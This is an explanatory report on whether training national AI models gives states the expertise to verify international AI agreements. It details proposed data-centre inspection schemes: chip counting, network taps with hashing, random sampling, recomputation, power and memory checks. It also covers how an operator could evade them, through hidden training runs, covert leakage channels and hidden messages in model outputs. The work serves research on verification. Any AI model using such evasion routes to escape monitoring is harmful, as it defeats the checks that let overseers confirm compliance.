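# National AI model building as a source of expertise for verifying AI agreements

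## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks whether the others are keeping it. The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons rely on declarations, instruments and visiting inspectors. Artificial intelligence (AI) has nothing comparable yet, though researchers have worked since about 2020 on ways for one state to check what another does in its large AI data centres. In the same period, several governments have begun to fund or direct the training of large AI models at home. Such an effort is a national model programme, whether public bodies or firms chosen by the state do the work.

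The claim is that a state that trains its own AI models gains the engineering knowledge to design checks on AI training and computing power, and to carry them out in a way that leads other states to believe the results.

The claim that building AI models gives a country expertise in verifying AI agreements combines three claims. The design claim is that building models teaches people how to decide what states should declare, what inspectors should measure and with which tools, and how much error to tolerate. The execution claim is that it teaches them to carry out the checks in somebody else's data centre, where the host may be cheating. The credibility claim is that it makes other governments more willing to accept what they report.

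One of these claims can be true while another is false. Good engineers may write sound rules but fail to spot cheating during an inspection, and even a flawless inspection may convince nobody if a rival carried it out. Each claim also has a weak version, that building models helps, and a strong version, that nobody can do the job without it. The weak version is easy to believe, but a government would still want to know whether spending the same money on training inspectors directly would help more. Little has been written on the question in this form, so much of the argument has to be inferred from neighbouring fields.

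### What training a model involves

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a fixed set of calculations and a very long list of numbers, called parameters, used in them. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. During training, the computer predicts the next fragment of a word (a token) in a stretch of text and compares its prediction with the actual token. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training, on worked examples and on graded attempts at tasks, turn the text predictor into an assistant or a programming tool.

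Compute is the computing power that all this takes, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter per token, and working out the corrections costs about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips never reach their theoretical peak for long, and the share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finishes in about 17 days.

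The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why experience building models might help with verifying agreements. Suppose a state declares this model and these chips, and says the run took 28 days. Utilisation would then be about 25%, which could be due to poor engineering, a month of hardware faults such as broken cables, or a second, undeclared job on the same machines. Someone who has kept such a run going through its failures has a sense of which explanation is likely, which other people would have to get elsewhere or do without.

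Japan and South Korea both have national programmes under way. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Noetra, a venture selected by a Japanese state agency, with 44 companies and organisations as investors. Noetra is developing models for robotics and industry and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project combines public support with competition among domestic consortia. The aims are economic and strategic. Brookings cites resilience, choice and bargaining power, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise presents "sovereign AI" as a way for a country to shape and use the technology in its national interest. Skill in verification would be a by-product, and the engineers at Noetra or in a Korean consortium would be the first to have it. For the claim to hold, that skill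 would then have to reach the officials who negotiate agreements and the people who carry out inspections.

### What verification would mean for AI

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. This could cover the size of a training run, whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised, how the model scored, and what people use it for afterwards. The scientists think some of this can be checked now or soon, including the amount of compute, its split between training and inference (running a finished model), the location of the chips and the origin of the training data. They do not think anyone can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove things about them to an outsider.

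Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with hardware. Training at the largest scale takes many chips in big buildings, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms. Chips also can't be copied like files. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a verification scheme needs fewer parties to cooperate.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, gives examples of statements an inspector might have to confirm. These include that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model on those chips is the one that passed an agreed set of tests, and that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds tools for such checks, so it has an interest in there being demand for them.

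Experts disagree about how close these methods are to working. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes needs purpose-built devices in the data centres, plus a separate facility that both sides have verified and that can compute on secret inputs without revealing them. The UN's advisers report that expert opinion on checks built into the hardware ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. This disagreement matters a good deal for the design claim, because a state that contributed now would be helping to invent the methods rather than applying established ones, and practical experience ought to count most at that stage.

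### The theory in favour

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that it is crucial even to nuclear weapons, which outsiders tend to think depend mainly on secret formulas. They reasoned that if all designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a later generation would come closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

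Their evidence included interviews with designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Buffett (2013), a US Air Force officer, summarises it in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*. A newcomer, even one with a physics degree, needed about five years to become useful and ten to count as fully experienced. Designers had computer programs to predict how a device would behave, but needed judgement to know which parts of the output to trust. Buffett also recounts that Soviet scientists received detailed descriptions and measurements of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945 but did not test their own until 1949. British scientists who had worked on parts of the wartime project still took five years to copy the bomb.

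The designers' distrust of their own programs carries over best, since an inspector also has to decide when to trust an instrument. The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that starts from drawings also has to build reactors and make plutonium, which would have taken years whatever its scientists knew. There is also a counter-case from the 1960s, when the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists, chosen because they didn't know the subject, to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded, but only on paper, so the case doesn't show how much know-how building the bomb would have required. All of this history concerns people who build weapons, and it leaves open whether people who check them need the same know-how.

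A second theory comes closer to that matter. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, take it in and apply it depends largely on what it already knows about related things. They call this ability absorptive capacity. Firms acquire much of it as a by-product of doing their own research or running their own factories. One psychological study they draw on found that students learning the programming language LISP did much better if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

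The argument for a national programme applies the same reasoning to a ministry instead of a firm. Inspectors receive declarations, logs and explanations from engineers who know far more than they do. A state whose own people have trained models can tell a plausible excuse from a poor one. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that brief exposure does little good, and that a firm that fails to invest early may be unable to enter the field later. They warn against relying on a few well-informed go-betweens, because their colleagues need enough background to understand what they report. By that reasoning, a handful of hired experts would not be enough for a verification agency.

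But extending Cohen and Levinthal's argument from firms to states is an inference. They wrote about commercial innovation, where a firm wants to use what it learns, whereas an inspector only has to judge it. They also mention that firms can build absorptive capacity directly, by sending staff for advanced technical training. If that works for inspectors too, a state does not need to build its own model to gain the expertise.

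### The theory against

Sociologists of science call the ability to judge a practice without practising it interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The third wave of science studies*, distinguish this ability to discuss a field competently with those who work in it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. The standard example is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to an American Scientist review of the pair's later book, he can pass for an expert when talking about the subject, though he can't run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

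If inspectors resemble Collins, the execution claim is doubtful, at least in its more demanding form. Much of an inspector's work is asking good questions and noticing bad answers.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that the category may be too broad. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins puts activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators on the same level of knowledge. Passing in conversation is also an easier test than catching a skilled deceiver, since the physicists were not trying to hide anything from Collins. The second reason is that this form of expertise, which the reviewer calls "parasitical", depends on a community of people who do the work, and the learner has to spend a long time among them. A state would therefore need access to model builders even if its inspectors never built anything. Those builders could be its own or the staff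 of a foreign company that lets visitors in. Much of the disagreement over national programmes is about whether access to a foreign company is good enough, and whether it would survive a political dispute.

### Why the question has come up now

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in Willison (2026), is for the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports that the signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but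 the letter does not ask for a slowdown now. Rival states could hardly use such means without a way to check on each other, so Amodo reads the letter as a call for verification tools.

Diplomacy has also advanced, though not as far as inspections. In late September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the American announcement refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, rather than as arms control.

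Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Before the meeting, Bessent had said that the two sides planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. That exchange would at least bring together technical people from both countries.

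In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In the United States, companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but these auditors will answer to an American arrangement, not to a foreign state. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no international AI agreement that provides for inspections, so any state that builds verification expertise now is preparing for a treaty that nobody has drafted yet.

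### What would count as evidence

One useful test is to compare an institution before and after it gained hands-on experience. Another is to compare people who worked on the same problem, some with that experience and some without. Comparing states that build models with states that do not would prove little, because the builders tend to be rich, with many engineers and large diplomatic services, and would probably do better at verification anyway.

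The strongest evidence for the design claim would be specific cases in which a proposed rule looked sound to lawyers and physicists until someone who had run training jobs showed how to evade it. The obvious place to look for a precedent is the chemical industry's part in shaping inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The claim would be weaker if people who had never trained a large model produced designs that survived hostile testing, or if the hard parts of the design turned out to be chip security and cryptography, since a team can train a good model while knowing very little about either.

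An experiment could test the execution claim. One group would hide an undeclared training job on a rack of chips, several teams of inspectors would get the same logs and the same number of hours, and the organisers would count how many teams found the job and how many raised false alarms. Amodo reports that a startup, Lucid Computing, already runs a similar testbed, in which a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. It tests devices rather than inspectors, but the organisers could add inspectors. If inspectors who had trained models did clearly better, that would support the claim, but if a course of a few months closed the gap, only the modest reading of the claim would hold. Without such a trial, we can look at the record of the state-run AI testing institutes, which evaluate models that companies have built.

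Evidence on credibility has to come from which inspectors governments accept, and whose findings they act on when those findings are unwelcome. It would support the claim if governments dismissed a report from people who had never built a model but accepted the same finding from a state that had. Turning inspectors away because they came from a competitor and might carry secrets home would be evidence against it. Governments might also trust the equipment and hardly trust the people at all. The UN's advisers find checks built into hardware attractive when rivals cannot agree on a third-party auditor, and they want many states to examine the components for hidden backdoors. A state that cannot examine a device must rely on another state's assessment, so expertise would still matter, but more in chips and code than in training models. The most favourable case for the credibility claim is probably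 a middle power that has its own models and offers to broker between Washington and Beijing, since it might know enough to be useful without being the rival that either side fears most.

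## How would inspectors check a training run or a data centre?

For now, any account of an inspection has to rely on proposed designs. The most detailed one for existing buildings is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published so that specialists can point out its mistakes. Most of the steps below follow it, with additions from other proposals.

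Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says that the chips only answer customers' requests with a finished model, and that nobody trains a new model there. Inspectors from a rival state have to find out whether this is true. Cankaya assumes that the company running the building, its government and every other company in the country may be cheating together, so "the operator" below means the whole inspected party. Cankaya also assumes that the inspectors would like to steal the model. The inspectors should therefore learn only whether the declaration is true, and this requirement explains most of the design's odd features.

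### Counting the chips and guarding the building

The operator first declares how many chips it has, where they are and what they do. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start doing this immediately because it requires access to the building but very little technology. They also think that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technical verification methods that don't exist yet.

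The high-tech alternative is a chip that reports its own location. For instance, it could answer signals from servers around the world, which would use the delay to calculate its maximum distance from them. This would spare the operator the visit. But it requires new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

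Inspectors must do more than count, because the later steps assume that data can enter and leave the chips only through cables they watch. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters and the devices they touch, and of the cabling of the inspectors' own instruments. Sensors would also raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio signals or sounds. So far, the work resembles guarding any other sensitive site and requires no experience of training models.

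### Fingerprinting the traffic

A network tap is a device on a data cable that records the data passing through or calculates a fingerprint of it, called a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short string of characters. The same data always give the same hash, and even the slightest change gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, and in practice nobody can find other data that would produce the same hash.

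Cankaya's plan puts taps on the cables that connect the monitored chips to the outside. The inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the data and a manifest listing which stretch of traffic contains which request and answer. If the operator later rewrites a customer's question to make a forbidden use look innocent, the new version won't match the hash that the inspectors already hold. The hash can't show that the operator described the record honestly in the first place, so the later steps have to establish that.

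The operator won't trust a tap built by the inspectors' country, because it might send out more than hashes, and the inspectors won't trust one built by the operator. The two sides can't settle this by taking a chip apart together to check that it is safe. Cankaya mentions a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

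*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting round this with an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused so that the light in one passes into both. The inspectors' device sends its hashes down a fibre, and the splitter gives the operator an exact copy of whatever leaves. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records and can see that nothing else went out. The splitter contains no electronics, so either side can examine it under a microscope. The proposed device also overwrites the parts of each data packet where a sender could hide a message, and forwards the packets at fixed times so that the gaps between them carry no information.

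A tap at the boundary makes it difficult to get the results of forbidden computing out, but doesn't prevent the computing itself. This is still useful if the results are large. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold secret leakage below a few thousand bits per second, but not to zero. At 1,000 bits per second, a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 50 years to leak. A short message could leak in seconds, so a tap makes it easier to enforce a rule against training a new model and taking it elsewhere than a rule against using a model to answer certain questions.

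### Drawing a sample

Inspectors can't recheck every record. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, our data centre of 10,000 chips would answer about 850 million a day. The inspectors therefore recheck a random sample, which they choose after all the records have been hashed, so that any later change to a record can be detected.

If a share f of the records is false, the chance that a single randomly drawn record is honest is 1 − f. The chance that all n records drawn are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

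P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of records, so as long as there are many more records than draws, 300 draws work as well for a billion records as for a million. Inspecting a very large data centre therefore need not cost much more than inspecting a small one.

But smaller shares of false records need larger samples. If one record in a thousand is false, 300 draws have only about a 26% chance of including a false one, and inspectors need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance. Whether one in a thousand matters depends on the size of the fleet. If the share of false records equals the share of chip time spent on hidden work, 1% false records in a data centre of 10,000 chips would hide enough chip time to train the illustrative model from the first section in almost five years. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, the same share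 would be enough to train it in about three months.

The formula also requires that inspectors recognise every false record they draw. If they recognise only half, f must be halved, and 300 draws catch a 1% violation about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% would take about 600 draws. A larger sample can therefore compensate for a mediocre test if the test misses false records at random. It can't help if the operator has found a kind of false record that the test never recognises.

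Cankaya argues that checking a small sample is enough because the operator wants to stay in the agreement while cheating. A single detection would expose it, whereas an open attacker can try again after each failure. The operator is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating. The taps and samples can raise the chance of being caught, but other governments decide the penalty.

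### Recomputing the records

The operator now sends the selected records to a sealed room inside the data centre, not to the inspectors. The room is cut off from every network and may be no bigger than three server racks. Cankaya wants it to contain at least three separate computer systems: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. Each system checks that the records match the hashes, then runs the declared model on the declared request and compares its answer with the recorded one, a step called recomputation. The room releases a verdict only if the systems agree, and if they find no problems, the verdict contains little more than the list of hashes that passed.

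The heavy calculation needs fast AI chips, which nobody can fully inspect. The design therefore gives the fast machine the customer's request but withholds the answer that the operator recorded, so even a sabotaged machine cannot copy it. A much simpler computer, which its owner can trust, compares the fast machine's answer with the recorded one.

An operator fails the check if it can't produce a record or produces one that doesn't match its hash. If the systems in the room produce different results, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation starts. A record that matches its hash but gives a different answer when recomputed is harder to judge, because the operator may have lied about which model it used or the mismatch may have an innocent cause.

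That is because computers round numbers as they calculate. A computer that kept only three significant digits could get two different answers when adding 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it started with 1,000 + 4, it would get 1,004 and round this to 1,000, and adding the second 4 would give 1,000 again. If it started with 4 + 4, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they divide enormous sums among many small processing units, and the order of the additions can change from run to run, depending on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chips process together.

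The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the text. A model produces an answer one token at a time, scoring every possible token and then using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on that choice. A recomputed answer could therefore differ from the recorded one from the tenth word onward, even though the operator did nothing wrong.

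One remedy is to set a tolerance, a limit on how far a recomputed result may differ from the recorded one before it counts as suspicious. For model outputs, the checker can give the model the full recorded answer and measure how likely each token was. This avoids the runaway effect and is faster, because the model can process a finished text in a single pass. If the operator has also recorded the random numbers, the checker knows which token the model should have chosen. Rounding produces wrong choices between nearly tied tokens, so a token that the declared model would hardly ever choose suggests that a different model wrote the text. DiFR, a method published in 2025, applies this kind of replay to whole sequences and gives a pass or fail with a stated level of statistical confidence. According to Cankaya, it can detect quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits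 to save money.

Setting the limit is partly a political choice. If it is too strict, honest operators will sometimes fail. If a test wrongly flags one honest record in 10,000, an inspector who draws 300 records has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and one who draws 3,000 every day will have a false alarm every three or four days on average. If the limit is too loose, an operator can cheat without being detected. Cankaya and colleagues consider the room for hidden messages in a model's outputs by far the largest remaining gap in their own scheme. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm, with each step revealing more information until they can tell a fault from a fraud. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

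Another remedy is to remove the differences altogether. Cankaya claims that recomputation can match to the last digit if the operator records the type of chip, the exact parameters, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software that makes its own model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, so the idea isn't confined to laboratories. Exact matching would make tolerances unnecessary, but the operator would have to keep much more precise records.

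Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. Such a proof lets an operator show mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it. The proofs are slow to produce. One published system took about 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. But checking only a sample of requests makes the method practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% sure that less than 0.03% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. These proofs work on whole numbers, though, so the rounding problem returns in another form.

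### Adding up the hours

Recomputation tests what the operator has declared but can't reveal a job that left no record, so inspectors also have to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Our 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests account for 200,000 of these, the operator has to show that the other 40,000 were idle or used for something harmless, or at least that they were too few for a forbidden training run.

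Power readings are a rough second check. A busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one, so a meter on the supply can show whether the 40,000 hours were really idle. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes such measurements as noisy and coarse, but notes that coarseness can be an advantage because it reveals few commercial secrets. A power reading is also harder to fake than a log that the operator's own machines produce.

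It is much harder to tell from the power supply what kind of work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably distinguish training from other work this way if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them. They think temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record what each known job looks like in the power data.

Inspectors could also test a chip's memory. Cankaya describes filling it with random data from the inspectors, who then request pieces of it at short notice. If the chip returns the correct data fast enough, its memory had no room for a hidden model. Testing the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and testing their storage drives would take hours. The machines can't serve customers during the test.

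### Why training is harder to check

If the operator declares a training run, such as the 28-day one in the first section, the same steps apply, but nearly all of them are harder.

When a finished model serves customers, the information useful to inspectors goes in and out as text. Even with the usual packaging, which adds about 200 bytes to every token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes up only about 200 kilobytes. During training, the chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model of 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, a million times as much. This traffic runs over the fast internal network, not the cables to the outside. Inspectors can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips that serve a model and tap what crosses it. For training, the boundary may have to enclose the entire cluster. Otherwise, inspectors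 have to tap the internal network, where Cankaya thinks they could probably afford to record only random samples.

Customer requests are also short and separate, so a checker can pick one and repeat it. A training run is a single calculation that lasts for weeks, and each step starts from the parameters left by the previous one. To repeat a piece from the middle, the checker needs a copy of the model saved just before it, as well as the exact data used and their order. Rounding differences carry over from one step to the next, so the repeated piece has to be short or the tolerance wide. A successful check also verifies only the piece that was repeated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such partial checks among the unsolved research problems.

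Inspectors would also need to explain why the declared run took 11 days longer than it should have. Real runs do lose time. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or almost eight a day. An honest log is therefore full of gaps and can be hard to tell from a dishonest one. Baker and colleagues would like a method for calculating the best achievable utilisation and the expected power draw from a declared job and a description of the cluster. They list this too as unsolved, and until someone solves it, inspectors would depend on their own judgement.

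A state that only wants to rule out training has an easier option. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside, which could deliver text to customers but would be far too slow for sharing corrections with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables and wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. But developers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a limit that works today might have to be tightened in a few years.

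Research has mostly started with the easier problem of proving which model is running. The workshop report calls this a testing ground for the whole field, since present methods can handle it and companies have commercial reasons to want it. The report lists evidence about training, such as the amount of compute used, as a direction for future work, but an agreement to slow AI development would need that evidence early on.

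### Six layers, and the data centre nobody declared

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Based on published research and 18 expert interviews, they propose six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers.

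| Layer | What it would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Needs trust in the chips' suppliers, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared use | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measure power and the like, to test whether recomputed work adds up to the total | Needs separate trusted computers, and the methods are incomplete |
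| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for contradictions between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence through human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The inspection described above combines taps with sensors and recomputation. Baker and colleagues consider the layers of verification largely independent, and say that any one of them, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. That is a strong claim for a whistleblower programme, whose effectiveness they call unclear. The case for combining layers is more persuasive, because an operator that has learned to deceive the taps still has to explain its electricity use and keep its engineers quiet, and skill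 at one of these doesn't help with the others. The layers that rely on people could also start soon, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

Equipment installed in a declared data centre doesn't help inspectors find an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Several modest sites can also train a model together, so a search for one huge building could miss the violation. Inspectors would first count the chips, using declarations, visits or factory monitoring, and then make sure that each chip stayed where it should be.

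Inspections depend on an accurate initial count of chips and on stopping smuggling afterwards. Chips that disappeared before the agreement would be missing from the inspectors' list, and intelligence agencies and informants would have to find them. The number of sites to inspect depends on the scale of activity that inspectors need to detect. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that smaller activities are left alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that under a ban, cheats would spread their work over many places, perhaps with 5,000 chips in each, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. An agency that planned for a few dozen giant sites could then have far more sites than its staff could inspect.

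### What the 2026 prototypes have shown

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is close to the central part of the inspection described above. It is also working separately on hashing data packets, analysing power use and wiping memory. Amodo has not announced any results from the pilot, and even a complete success would apply to only one rack.

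The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for fingerprinting traffic exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 million bits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. They think the speed problem is solvable, since stock exchanges and armed forces already use taps and other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If they are right, the device remains unbuilt for lack of funding, which a government of moderate means could provide.

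Recomputation is somewhat further along. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters, including the rounding, though the software is still slow. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles the mismatches between honest runs. Both concern finished models. The memory test is less advanced. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish data in one server from data in the server next to it.

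All these results come from the people who designed the methods, and cooperative trials provide little evidence of what a hostile state could do. Lucid Computing's test bed, which uses independent attackers, is meant to fill that gap. The published work also doesn't settle practical questions such as how to install the taps securely and power them. Cankaya doesn't know in detail what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, although the estimate of what the taps would cost depends on it. Someone who runs such a data centre could presumably find out in a few hours.

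Harack and colleagues' estimate that states could have working verification within a few years is only just compatible with all this, since they assumed a serious effort and the present one consists of a few small teams. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, an overview by a self-described non-expert published on 1 December, judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The overview suggests that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work, so with each improvement in verification, states would give up less to keep an agreement.

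## Which of the skills needed come from training models?

Most of the specialists that verification researchers are trying to recruit do not train models for a living. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed what to build first and who should build it. The workshop was initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The account ends with a list of wanted engineers and scientists, including programmers of FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture), data-centre network engineers, experts in optical chips, designers of analog circuits, cryptographers, researchers who prove mathematically that a design does what it should, security specialists, people who build hardware for high-speed trading, and independent hackers. The list also includes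 machine-learning systems engineers, who get models to train and run efficiently on many chips. They are the only group listed whose daily work is close to training.

A list like this shows which people a field lacks, not how much each of them matters. The workshop was mostly about devices, so it called for people who build them. Participants debated, for instance, whether demonstration taps should use ready-made network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. The announcement of the larger meeting in May, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, invited people with expertise in machine learning, cryptography, systems, hardware security and AI policy. Machine learning was only one of these five fields, and it covers much more than training large models.

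No inspectorate exists yet, so nobody can ask its staff which skills they use. The table below infers them from the proposed inspection steps.

| Inspection step | Main skill | Where people usually learn it | What training models adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and guarding the building | Reading site plans and cabling, using seals and cameras | Site security, running data centres | Almost nothing |
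| Tapping the cables | Designing fast, simple network devices | Chip and network engineering | A sense of what traffic each kind of job produces |
| Fingerprinting the records | Cryptography | Cryptography and security | Nothing |
| Drawing a sample | Statistics | Statistics, auditing | Nothing |
| Repeating a finished model's answers | Knowing how chips and software round numbers | Serving models to many users | Some help, as the software overlaps |
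| Repeating a piece of a training run | Handling saved copies, data order and software settings | Training models | Most of the skill |
| Accounting for chip-hours | Judging plausible utilisation and honest failures | Training models, running clusters | Much of the skill |
| Reading power meters | Electrical measurement | Analog engineering, running clusters | Knowing which jobs draw how much power |
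| Testing memory for hidden models | Precise timing of hardware | Hardware security | Little |
| Interviewing staff | Questioning engineers and noticing contradictions | Investigation, long contact with model builders | Better questions |
| Attacking the scheme before a cheat does | Finding what the designers overlooked | Hacking, hardware security | Ideas about what a cheat would want to run |

Training experience helps most with the two steps that deal with training runs. Inspectors would need a good deal of it to verify an agreement to slow down the development of new models, because they would have to judge whether a declared training run explains what a cluster did for a month. If an agreement only restricted what finished models may do, inspectors would need little training experience, and a state could hire network engineers and cryptographers for the job.

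### Accounting for a month of computing

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and declares that it spent 30 days training one model on them. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the cluster could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The declared model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³ = 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Utilisation was therefore 30%.

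If 30% is the best rate this operator could have managed, the run accounts for the cluster's whole month. If the operator could have reached 40%, the cluster could have performed 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, and 2.6 × 10²⁴ of them are unaccounted for. That is enough to train a second model with 30 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens. An inspector therefore needs to know which rate is plausible to tell whether a second model exists.

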